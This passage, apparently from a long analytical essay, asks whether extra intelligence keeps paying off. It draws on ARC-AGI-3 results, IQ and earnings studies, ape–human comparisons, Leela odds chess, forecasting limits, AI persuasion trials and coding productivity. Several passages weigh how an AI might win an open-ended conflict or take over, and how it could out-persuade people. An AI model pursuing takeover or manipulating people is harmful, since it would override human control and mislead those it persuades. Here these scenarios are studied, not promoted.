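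But the adapter's score is legitimate. A human player remembers her thinking from one move to the next, and it would be strange to test her learning by erasing that memory every turn. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in July Chollet ruled out harnesses custom-made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings open to every customer, provided that companies state the settings and the cost. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the adapter seems at least as informative about how fast a system can learn.

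An experiment involving researchers from Duke University shows why Chollet objects to custom-made harnesses. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The builders had put their own understanding of the first game into the harness, much as ANALOGY's developer had done with his program.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That baseline is the median among people who finished a level. At the benchmark's launch, The Decoder had described a tougher one, the second-best of ten first-time players. The Astra run that scored 99.9% cost almost $19,000. That would be about $139 a game if the run had covered all 135 games in the benchmark, but it covered fewer, so the actual figure was higher. Human participants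 received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC research, found that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, and takes this as support for Chollet's approach. But the survey compares costs, and a system can learn a lot from each move even when the computation behind that move is expensive.

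### Better learners or better preparation?

The strongest evidence that AI has become better at learning comes from ARC-AGI-3. Astra's top scores come from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, so nobody could simply have taught it the solutions. The records of its play also look like learning. Astra invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "retract10 to2", to track how the game's mechanisms worked and what to do next. In a separate trial that let it write code, it began a maze game by writing a program to find its way around, then added rules for combat, a model of the moving patrols, and a check of its predictions against what happened. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls the model "a meaningful step change", including in how efficiently it learns.

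On the older puzzles, preparation probably explains much more. A language model receives these puzzles as grids of numbers that stand for colours. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the foundation's own analysis, reports that some models used the correct colours although nobody had mentioned them. Their training data evidently included ARC material, so the format was no longer new to them, though they had not necessarily memorised the answers.

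Small specialised systems provide similar evidence. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard after training from scratch. o3 scored 3.0%, though it could do a vast number of things that the smaller model presumably can't. The tests aren't identical, but a measure of general intelligence shouldn't rank the smaller model above o3. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* makes the broader complaint that laboratories simply overpower such tests with newer methods.

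Success on the grids also transferred poorly to the games. In ARC Prize's table, the model Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scores 57.5% and 0.42%. If a high score on the grids showed a general ability to learn, we would expect these models to score more than a few per cent on simple games. ARC-AGI-3 has harsher scoring, but not harsh enough to explain gaps this large.

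It is harder to say how much preparation explains the results on the games. Developers can build their own practice games, and OpenAI was clearly paying close attention to the benchmark by July. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on competing definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), warns that tests of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. A bigger problem is that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't account for what a player already knows. In 2019 Chollet wrote that AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes shouldn't take it, which on a strict reading would exclude every large language model. Adult humans have also played games before, though far fewer than a developer could generate.

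Each version of ARC-AGI has lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about six years, ARC-AGI-2 about eighteen months and ARC-AGI-3 about six months. This could be because AI systems got better at learning, or because companies learned what to expect from ARC Prize. But Astra could not work out the rules of an unpublished game just from being familiar with the format. The results are good evidence that the best systems can now learn small, well-defined games in about as few moves as people, which they could not do at the start of 2026. The results are much weaker evidence that these systems can learn a job or a new field of science, where feedback is slow and nobody has fixed the rules.

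### How Chollet's position has moved

Soon after ARC-AGI-3 launched, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in the scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. That improvement came within six months. Once the leading models worked out how a game functioned, they generally played about as efficiently as people. This refuted ARC Prize's prediction that action efficiency would keep separating humans from AI. ARC Prize had reasoned that even an AI that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person.

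ARC Prize (2025) said in December 2025 that AGI still required new ideas. After testing Astra, it celebrated a major milestone in a post that Chollet reviewed before publication, but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks. It had already said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. TNW quotes its other co-founder, Mike Knoop, as saying, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

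In 2017 Chollet called an intelligence explosion impossible. The ARC Prize foundation is now exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. Measuring self-improvement doesn't require Chollet to expect an explosion, and nothing Astra did contradicts his argument that each gain makes the next one harder. But his 2019 definition of intelligence allowed for machines that learn more efficiently than people, and such machines now seem to exist for one narrow kind of task.

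Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will mainly test the ability to invent new ideas rather than apply known ones. Inventing ideas is closer to what AI research demands. The first scores will probably be low however advanced AI is by then, because ARC Prize designs each version around tasks that current systems can't do. A cleaner test would use a model that finished training before the format became public and that ARC Prize hadn't used to choose the tasks.

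## Do abler people and larger-brained species achieve disproportionately more?

ARC-AGI measures how quickly a system learns, but not what anyone gains by learning faster. One way to find out is to compare people, since armies and schools have tested the ability of hundreds of thousands of them and tax records show what many later earned. Another is to compare species. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and humans have achieved far more. Hanson and Chollet have both compared people to argue that returns to intelligence are modest, while Yudkowsky has compared species to argue that they are large.

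Chollet's version concerns IQ, a scale with an average of 100 on which about one person in 44 scores above 130. In his 2017 essay, quoted in Mind Matters (2018), he claimed that IQ stops predicting achievement after a certain point. He saw no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have a great impact than someone with an IQ of 130. The physicist Richard Feynman reported a score of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had 124. Chollet estimated that roughly 50,000 people alive have IQs of 170 or more, and asked how many of them would ever solve a problem a tenth as significant as Watson's.

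### Are the highest earners the ablest?

The best-known evidence for a plateau comes from Sweden. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used the scores of men who took the army's compulsory ability test at 18 or 19. The researchers followed the earnings of 59,387 men for eleven years around the age of 40, according to extracts on the blog Wash Park Prophet (2023). Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

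This resembles what Chollet described, but the study gives the average ability of men at each level of pay, whereas returns to intelligence concern the average pay of men at each level of ability. Suppose that 1,000 out of 10,000 men are very able. A fifth of them become lawyers, compared with 2% of the rest, and luck alone then decides which tenth of the lawyers are paid the most. Very able men make up 53% of the best-paid lawyers and 53% of the other lawyers, so ability stops rising with pay among lawyers. Yet a very able man is ten times as likely as one of the rest to become one of the best-paid lawyers. The researchers' explanation also involves luck, along with social background, according to the University of Amsterdam (2023).

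The plateau may not exist outside Sweden, either. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis on more than 330,000 Finnish men. Average ability kept rising with earnings, and rose fastest near the top. It was at about the 60th percentile for men at the 80th percentile of earnings, the 68th for men at the 90th, and the 80th for the top 1%. Terviö also measured how earnings change with ability, which is the comparison that matters for returns. Average earnings rose across the whole range of ability, with slightly larger increases at the top. He later found the same pattern with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg in data on over 350,000 men each in Finland and Norway, according to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024).

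Terviö called the difference from Sweden a mystery. He suggested, among other explanations, that the two countries may separate earnings from investment income differently. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, found that the Swedish army's ability scores predict income from capital almost three times as strongly as income from work. If the ablest Swedes take much of their income as dividends, a study of wages would leave it out. But when Terviö excluded business owners' income from the Finnish figures, the results hardly changed.

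In Bastani's figures, one standard deviation more ability goes with about 22% higher earnings from work and, among men with any capital income, about 80% more of it. If the 22% held across the whole range of ability, a man three standard deviations above average, roughly the ablest in 740, would earn 1.8 times as much from work as an average man. This supports Hanson's remark that cleverer people earn only modestly more.

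But pay is a poor guide to what somebody contributes to research. People who make discoveries usually collect only a small part of the value, while other people's pay rises for reasons unrelated to their ability. Böhm's *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart* found that pay in Swedish finance surged without any improvement in the talent working there. Pay also depends on qualifications. Hauser's *Causes and Consequences of Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Course* (2010) concluded that IQ affects economic success almost entirely through schooling. The returns to cognitive skills also change with the economy. For Finnish men in their late thirties, they fell between 2001 and 2015, according to *Evolving Returns to Personality* (2024).

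Patents are more relevant than pay to an intelligence explosion. Terviö cites research by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who found that about 7% of Finnish men with the highest score in a test of visual reasoning are inventors, compared with under 1% of those who scored below the median. Ability therefore seems to make much more difference to invention than to pay, although some of the gap may reflect education and family background.

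### Is there a threshold?

Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris looked for a point beyond which ability stops helping and found none, nor any disadvantage to being very able. Their paper, *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021), used four studies that had followed a total of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. For each outcome in work, education, health or social life, they compared a straight line relating ability to the outcome with a line that could bend. The straight line explained between 0.2% and 25.6% of the variation on average, depending on the outcome, and letting it bend explained only about another 0.1%.

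That makes a threshold at an IQ of 120 unlikely, but it doesn't show whether an IQ of 170 is better than one of 130. Only about one person in 650,000 has an IQ above 170, so a representative sample of this size would probably include none, though it would include about 65 people above 145.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, reaches further up the scale. It recruited children of about 12 or 13 who had taken the SAT, an American university admissions test. In *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research*, Wai, Brown and Chabris (2018) consider the SAT a reasonable proxy for general ability. Because its questions are meant for 17-year-olds, it distinguishes between children who would all get nearly full marks in an ordinary school test. Within the top 1%, children in the highest quarter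 later earned more doctorates, published more scientific papers and held more patents than those in the lowest quarter. Of 320 who had scored at about the one-in-10,000 level, 44% had doctorates by their late thirties, compared with about 2% of Americans.

These children also had more encouragement than most, and a doctorate doesn't show that someone has made a discovery. The patents are stronger evidence that ability still matters above 130. If it didn't, we wouldn't expect differences among twelve-year-olds who were nearly all above that level to predict who would invent things decades later.

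### Why Feynman's score proves little

Chollet's examples are consistent with this, because far more people have IQs in the 120s than above 145. A population of ten million has about 685,000 people in the first group and 13,500 in the second. If one in 10,000 of the first group and one in 1,000 of the second become great scientists, about 68 great scientists will have IQs in the 120s and 14 will have IQs above 145. Most of them will then have fairly ordinary scores, and 99.9% of the very high scorers will never become great scientists, even though they were ten times as likely to as people in the 120s.

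Chollet's figure of 50,000 people with scores of 170 or above is also uncertain. It fits a scale with a standard deviation of 16 points. With the more usual 15 points, only about 12,000 people would score that high.

Individual scores are also unreliable at that level. A few careless mistakes can lower a high scorer's result by many points, and luck can raise it somewhat. Many tests also have a low ceiling. The Swedish and Finnish armies summarise their results on a nine-point scale whose top band is defined as starting 1.75 standard deviations above average, at an IQ of about 126, so a conscript with Feynman's reported score could get the same nine as the ablest man in the country.

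Looking only at famous scientists adds another distortion. Someone with a modest IQ score probably needs exceptional persistence or luck to become famous, while someone with a very high score needs less of either. IQ would then predict little about who is greatest among the famous, even if it strongly affected who became famous.

### The trouble with a rank

Better data on IQ still wouldn't show whether returns diminish, because an IQ score is essentially a rank. It measures how rare someone's test performance is, not how much more thinking they can do than anyone else. *Hive Mind*, a book by the economist Garett Jones, compares measuring intelligence to ranking a hundred computers without knowing their processor speeds. Suppose the best of those computers earns its owner three times as much as the middle one. Returns to speed diminish considerably if it is ten times as fast, but they are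 enormous if it is 10% faster, and the ranking is the same either way.

People may well be like the second set of computers, since their brains are roughly the same size and their neurons run at roughly the same speed. Yudkowsky observed that von Neumann was much more than twice as productive as an average scientist-aged adult of his era, though his brain was apparently not even twice as large. Yudkowsky didn't conclude that a slightly larger brain brings huge returns, because other differences between brains probably matter more. But if all those differences are small compared with the possible differences between machines, the human data cover only a short stretch of the curve, which can look straight there whatever its shape further on.

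### From apes to people

Yudkowsky therefore relied on the much larger difference between people and other apes. He pointed out that evolution had not needed exponentially more time for each advance. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the earlier step from *Australopithecus*, an ancestor with a much smaller brain, to *Homo erectus*. He admitted that this was a great simplification.

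His more careful argument starts from the energy the human brain uses, about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19%. If more thinking would bring little benefit, or more neurons would add little thinking, natural selection should favour a smaller brain and leave the saved energy for something else, such as the immune system. But our ancestors' brains grew as they became more efficient. Yudkowsky inferred that extra neurons were still adding useful thought, which was still helping our ancestors survive and reproduce.

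This is good evidence that returns had not run out at the level of an ape. It doesn't show how steep they were, because most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees probably lies in how the brain works rather than in its size. Yudkowsky thought the fossil record at least counted against the idea that equal gains in thinking always require exponentially more hardware, since brains grew fourfold and not a hundredfold. Even that is doubtful, because a fourfold increase is two doublings, and without a unit of thinking nobody can tell whether they brought more than two equal gains.

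Brain growth also seems to have stopped. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, and Yudkowsky accepted that the benefits of more thinking, measured in descendants, may recently have levelled off. But the number of descendants someone has is a poor measure of intellectual achievement, since the mathematician John von Neumann had only one child.

### How much was culture?

A bigger objection is that no human brain could have reached the Moon on its own. There are far more people than chimpanzees, and they pass on what they learn through speech and writing. We can't credit better individual brains with whatever part of the Moon landing came from larger numbers and shared knowledge. Yudkowsky set out this objection at length himself. If our ancestors crossed a threshold beyond which knowledge could accumulate, most of the gain may have come from crossing it, and an AI could not cross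 it again.

Experiments with children and apes give this view some support. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but scored about twice as high on social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone. In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues published an experiment with a three-stage puzzle box, in which each stage built on the one before. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage. Many three- and four-year-old children reached it within a few hours, and they helped and copied one another.

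Human brains can also do badly without the right culture. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies and died at Cooper Creek in Australia, where Aboriginal people had lived for thousands of years. They ate nardoo, a local fern, without preparing it as the local people did, which probably made them weaker. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses such cases to argue that people survive mainly on inherited know-how. History supports this too, since our brains have hardly changed in the past thousand years. Yudkowsky himself explained the difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first mainly by a long series of discoveries, each of which needed earlier ones.

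But culture is of little use to a brain that can't absorb it. From 1966, Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe among people and taught her more than a hundred signs from American Sign Language. A three-year-old child knows many more words and soon uses them to learn almost everything else. Yudkowsky suggested that even chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably never understand linear algebra. Brains and culture multiply each other's effects, so there may be no correct way to divide the credit between them.

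For AI, it matters more whether a jump like this could happen again. Yudkowsky was very sceptical that a species as young as ours had already crossed every important threshold. He argued that people share knowledge slowly and lose much of it, so we might be only 1% of the way past the threshold for pooling what we know, though he acknowledged that the first 1% might bring most of the benefit. He thought the case for a final threshold of general understanding was even weaker, given how many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. He is right that nobody has shown that we have crossed all these thresholds, but that isn't evidence that another one is close. We also can't infer from a single past jump how often small improvements produce large ones.

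### Minds that run in many copies

Today's AI systems have already got much of the benefit of human culture from their training data, and they can't get it a second time. But they may be able to share knowledge far better than we do, since each new copy of a model starts with everything the original has learned.

Copying makes even modest returns to ability important. If the earnings figures are right, the ablest worker in 740 is worth 1.8 average workers. A thousand copies of that worker would be worth 1,800 average workers, almost entirely because of the number of copies. Ability seems to matter more in research. On the Finnish figures, a thousand men with the highest visual reasoning score would include about 70 inventors, compared with fewer than ten among a thousand men from the lower half. But a thousand copies of one inventor would probably produce less than a thousand different inventors,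 because the copies would tend to have the same ideas.

A billion more chimpanzees would not have reached the Moon, and neither would chimpanzees that thought a thousand times as fast. More copies and greater speed are valuable only when a system is already able enough to build on its own results and those of others. Comparing chimpanzees with humans doesn't show how able a system must be, because the comparison includes only one species below that threshold and one above it.

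We can't learn about the effects of speed from the studies of earnings and patents, because nobody has ever observed a person who thinks a thousand times as fast as everyone else. Yudkowsky thought speed would help most where each discovery depends on the last. If adding researchers were enough, Intel could have brought out new chips twice as quickly by doubling its research staff. He also noted that most laboratories shut down overnight so that their researchers can sleep, which suggests that the researchers' thinking, rather than the equipment, limits their progress. Astronomers, however, already use every available minute on the big telescopes, so he wrote that doubling their thinking speed might only frustrate them more.

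## Which tasks stop rewarding extra intelligence?

Telescope time is one of many things that can hold researchers back however fast they think. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote about such limits in a 2024 essay, which Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes. Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its marginal return. Amodei's example was an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. If it has 100 planes and 80 pilots, hiring 20 more pilots puts 20 more planes in the air, but the next 20 pilots would have nothing to fly. He wanted people to ask, in the same way, what runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

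*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an unofficial guide to the essay, lists the five limits he had in mind. Experiments take time, some of the necessary data don't exist yet, some systems are intrinsically complex, people may resist change or have to stay involved, and nobody can break the laws of physics. These limits overlap somewhat, but they suggest four main reasons why a task may stop rewarding extra intelligence: performance has a ceiling, the outcome is unpredictable, the missing information can only come from experiments, or the work depends on something else that is slow or scarce.

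Amodei expected these limits to hold AI back heavily at first, and AI to get around them over time, except for the laws of physics. Even so, he thought they would make the effect of AI building better AI smaller than people might imagine. A reader in the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* disagreed, and didn't see how anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks couldn't be sped up or avoided. Nobody can be confident of that, but this doesn't mean a way exists, and intelligence helps much more with some of these obstacles than with others.

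### Playing chess a piece down

Arithmetic clearly has a point beyond which extra intelligence doesn't help, because a sum has only one right answer. Barak and Edelman (2022) recall in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that NASA still employed people to do calculations in the 1960s. A ten-dollar calculator now outperforms all of them, and a more intelligent calculator would be no better.

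In a contest, the point at which extra intelligence stops helping depends on the opponent. A chess player who starts without a knight should lose every game to a perfect opponent, however able she is, but ability might make up for the missing knight against people, because they make mistakes. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, have been testing this by starting it without some of its pieces.

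The program lost its first such match against an elite grandmaster, David Navara, in March 2024. By December it had a neural network trained specially for these handicaps, and it beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes a longer series against another grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players, then lost 14–2 despite starting with an extra knight. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) reports that he expected an extra rook to help him much more, but he lost that match too. The slow games in the last row of the table come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

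| Opponent | Leela starts without | Time for each human player | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navara (March 2024) | a knight | fast games | 2, 2, 6 |
| Lenderman (2024) | a knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14, 2, 2 |
| Liang (December 2024) | a knight | fast games | 6, 7, 1 |
| Nakamura (2025) | a rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 7, 5, 2 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem (November 2025) | a rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18, 8, 5 |

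In early 2026 the chess program Leela Chess Zero started games without its queen, the most powerful piece, while its opponents started without one knight. Several grandmasters competed for a $300 prize for the first to beat it over a long series of fast games. Only Jeffery Xiong won his series, by 20 to 14, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

The program does this partly by keeping the position complicated. Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project, explained that a player who is behind should avoid even exchanges, because it's better to be down 9 to 8 than 5 to 4. Most people eventually overlook something. In Jerusalem, no human won without playing at least 97% accurately, as measured by another chess program, and some who played over 90% accurately still lost.

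More time helps people a great deal. The Jerusalem players had an average Elo rating of 2166, well below grandmaster level, but they won five games and drew eight. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that its program, playing without a rook, performs about 600 points worse when its opponents have 90 minutes than when they have three. A 600-point gap between two players corresponds to odds of about 32 to one. In slow chess at knight odds, it would probably take a strong grandmaster, rated around 2600, to match the program. Joel Benjamin, rated 2473, did slightly better than even in January 2025. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes a report that he led by 4 to 3 with one game left.

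In chess, a stronger player can win with surprisingly less material, though a weaker player can also make up for lower ability with extra material or time. But skill can't replace all of the material, because a player with only a king can't checkmate anyone.

These games are much weaker evidence about open-ended conflict. Both players can see the whole board, the rules never change, and losing a game does the program no harm. By December 2025 it had played over a million games at various odds, but nobody can practise taking over the world that many times. Its opponents also had to play without a computer's help. A grandmaster with an extra knight and an ordinary chess program would presumably win almost every game. But a real conflict also allows things that chess forbids, such as lying, recruiting allies and stealing the other side's resources, so ability might matter more there than in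 chess.

### When errors keep doubling

In a chaotic system, tiny errors in what you know about the present grow until they ruin the forecast. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 32 times its starting size. That takes five doublings, so you can see ten days ahead. Each time you halve the starting error, it takes one more doubling to reach that same size, so you gain only two more days.

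| How far ahead you can see | Starting error needed, compared with today's |
|---|---|
| 10 days | the same |
| 12 days | a half |
| 20 days | 1/32 |
| 30 days | 1/1,024 |
| 90 days | about a trillionth |

The numbers are invented, but in any system whose errors double at a fixed rate, the range of the forecast grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy of the starting measurements. Intelligence alone may not reduce the starting error much either, since that usually requires measuring more things in more places.

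An able system could still do well in a world it can't predict, because it might not need the prediction. A farmer who doesn't know whether it will rain in three months can build a reservoir. Averages are also often easier to predict than events. We know that July will be warmer than January in London without knowing the weather on any particular day. Practical returns could be high even where forecasting ability has nearly stopped improving, because forecasting slightly further ahead can matter a lot. Two more days' warning of a hurricane might save thousands of lives.

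### Do long plans gain less from ability?

Barak and Edelman applied the argument about forecasting to companies and countries. They called a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design or a piece of software. By contrast, nobody can confidently assess a company's strategy for the next decade until the company has tried it. The further ahead a planner looks, the more the outcome depends on chance and on how other people react, so over long periods a very sophisticated plan does little better than a rule of thumb.

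Barak and Edelman concluded that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. People could use AI engineers too, so in a conflict, an AI with long-range plans of its own would have to defeat people who had powerful AI on their side. They thought its advantage in long-range planning would be too small for that.

Barak and Edelman's evidence from human careers is rather weak. In Swedish army tests, doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.85 for the chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees and 0.7 for members of parliament. Yet those chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argued that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, companies would choose their leaders from the top 0.1%. But the average ability of people in a job doesn't show how much ability helps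 them do it, which is also the problem with the Swedish earnings data. In their own table, chief executives of the smallest companies scored 0.4, those of medium-sized ones 0.6 and those of the largest 0.85, which is what we'd expect if ability did help people run companies.

The argument from chaos is better, but long-term success doesn't always require long-term prediction. An investor who gains 1% on her rivals every month is 3.3 times as rich as they are after ten years, even if she never thinks more than a month ahead. Barak and Edelman could reply that this is only a series of short tasks, and that her rivals could use AI for those as well. That reply works if her rivals have AI as good as hers and use it as quickly, but not if she got it first and kept it to herself.

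A reader also objected that science, which Barak and Edelman treated as short-term work, often depends on very long programmes. Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and nobody could be sure it was useful until Perelman turned it into a proof. Another reader pointed out that an AI would need only one long-range strategy that people couldn't match. Barak and Edelman had claimed only that AI was unlikely to have much of an advantage in long-range strategy, not that such a strategy was impossible.

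### Facts that only an experiment can supply

Ability also stops helping when the answer can't be worked out from what anyone already knows. Suppose a drug takes five years to test, one candidate in ten works, and a laboratory tests one at a time. On average it will need ten trials, which take fifty years. If a better scientist chooses so well that half her candidates work, the average falls to two trials and ten years. Even a perfect scientist, who would choose correctly the first time, would have to wait five years for the result.

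In this example, extra ability saves forty years at first, then at most five more, and then nothing. The laboratory could also have saved most of the time by testing ten drugs at once, which takes money and patients rather than intelligence. To get below five years, someone would have to invent a quicker test that doctors trusted. A capable AI might well do that for some drugs, but it's hard to see what a quicker test would measure if the question is whether a treatment is still safe after five years.

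Laboratory work can also be difficult because it takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could help people with almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of the time. The novices worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

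The trial had nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also tended to get further through the steps. Their clearest advantage was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of those without the models, though this difference could have been due to chance.

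The results don't show that intelligence had stopped helping. The models frequently produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so more capable ones might have helped more. But the participants still had to handle the equipment themselves, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. To measure how returns change, researchers would have to give models of different ability to different groups and compare the results.

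Computers are much quicker to experiment on. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI systems on simulated attacks against company networks, in which each successful step gives the attacker access to the next. The attacker can usually find out within seconds whether a guess was right. These simulations are less informative about attacks on real companies, whose staff might notice the intruder and shut it out.

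### Do people resist clever arguments?

Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence would help much with manipulating people. They wrote that anyone who has tried to talk a dog into giving up a bone knows that being cleverer than the dog has diminishing returns. There is now much better evidence about people than this analogy.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change with the effect of a chat about a non-political topic.

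Ordinary people shifted opinion by 4.7 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours, but AI shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. Forty-three of them returned after another eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points.

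The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. Its arguments weren't obviously better, and when the researchers held it to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuasion closely tracked the logarithm of the number of checkable claims in a conversation, so going from 10 claims to 20 added about as much as going from 20 to 40. The claims' accuracy seemed to make little difference. The AI beat the best human persuaders despite these diminishing returns because it could produce so many more claims.

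In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p and AI raised it by 21p.

Most of this effect wore off. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who had discussed policies and replied, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. Participants had also agreed to take part and were paid, and a typical policy conversation took about fourteen minutes, which few voters would give a stranger. Repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect, but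 these experiments didn't test that.

### More code, but not many more releases

Software should be one of the easiest places for AI to have a large effect, since AI can do so much of the work itself. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, matching those who adopted AI tools with similar developers and comparing what happened afterwards. Tools that complete lines of code were associated with a 40% rise in commits, the saved changes developers make to a project. The total rise was 140% with the addition of agents that work alongside a developer, and 180% with agents that work on their own.

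But the same developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. App stores received more new apps, but people didn't download more apps or write more reviews.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between code and releases to steps that still need people. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, extra units of one input are useless without more of the other, as with planes and pilots, and 0.25 is close to that. Under the standard formula, if AI and human effort start out equally important, doubling AI effort raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, and even an infinite amount would add almost nothing more.

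The equal starting weights are only an illustration, but they show how quickly a scarce input can stop progress. The result would change if AI learned to do the testing, reviewing and decision-making that people do now, because human effort would no longer be scarce in the same way and the estimate of 0.25 would no longer apply. That estimate also wouldn't tell us much about the missing downloads, since people have limited time to use apps, however good the programmers are.

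### Where the evidence is getting old

In software and biology, AI's help was most visible in the early steps and faded before the final result. In persuasion, AI's effect was large at the end of a conversation but mostly gone months later. This suggests that practical returns to ability are likely to be highest where an AI can do the whole job, quickly find out whether it worked, and finish before anything else interferes. Fast chess meets these conditions, but drug development mostly doesn't. AI research falls somewhere in between, since much of it is software but large experiments take time and computing power.

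None of the studies compared a wide enough range of AI ability to show where extra intelligence stops helping. The biology trial used the oldest models, from mid-2025, well before the systems that can now learn unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people. Newer models might make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences, but cells would take just as long to grow. The persuasion experiments used somewhat newer models, up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their successors could presumably write more, but most people already need over a minute to read a 294-word reply.

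In their 2022 essay, Barak and Edelman expected it to be very hard to train AI on long tasks by rewarding success at the end. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, about 35% of attempts get through ten steps, but only one in 38,000 gets through a hundred. At that time, this kind of training had worked mainly in games. Developers have since used it far more widely, including for agents that write software, so the training problem looks less serious than it did, but this doesn't make the world any easier to predict.

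## Does research get harder faster than researchers improve?

Slow trials and scarce data limit what an AI could achieve with extra ability. An intelligence explosion could also fail if improvements to AI became harder to find faster than AI became better at finding them. Human researchers have long faced this problem. In most fields that economists have measured, each further gain has taken more researchers.

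The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared how fast various technologies improved with how much research went into them. They had already published their method and most of their results in a 2017 working paper.

### Eighteen times the researchers

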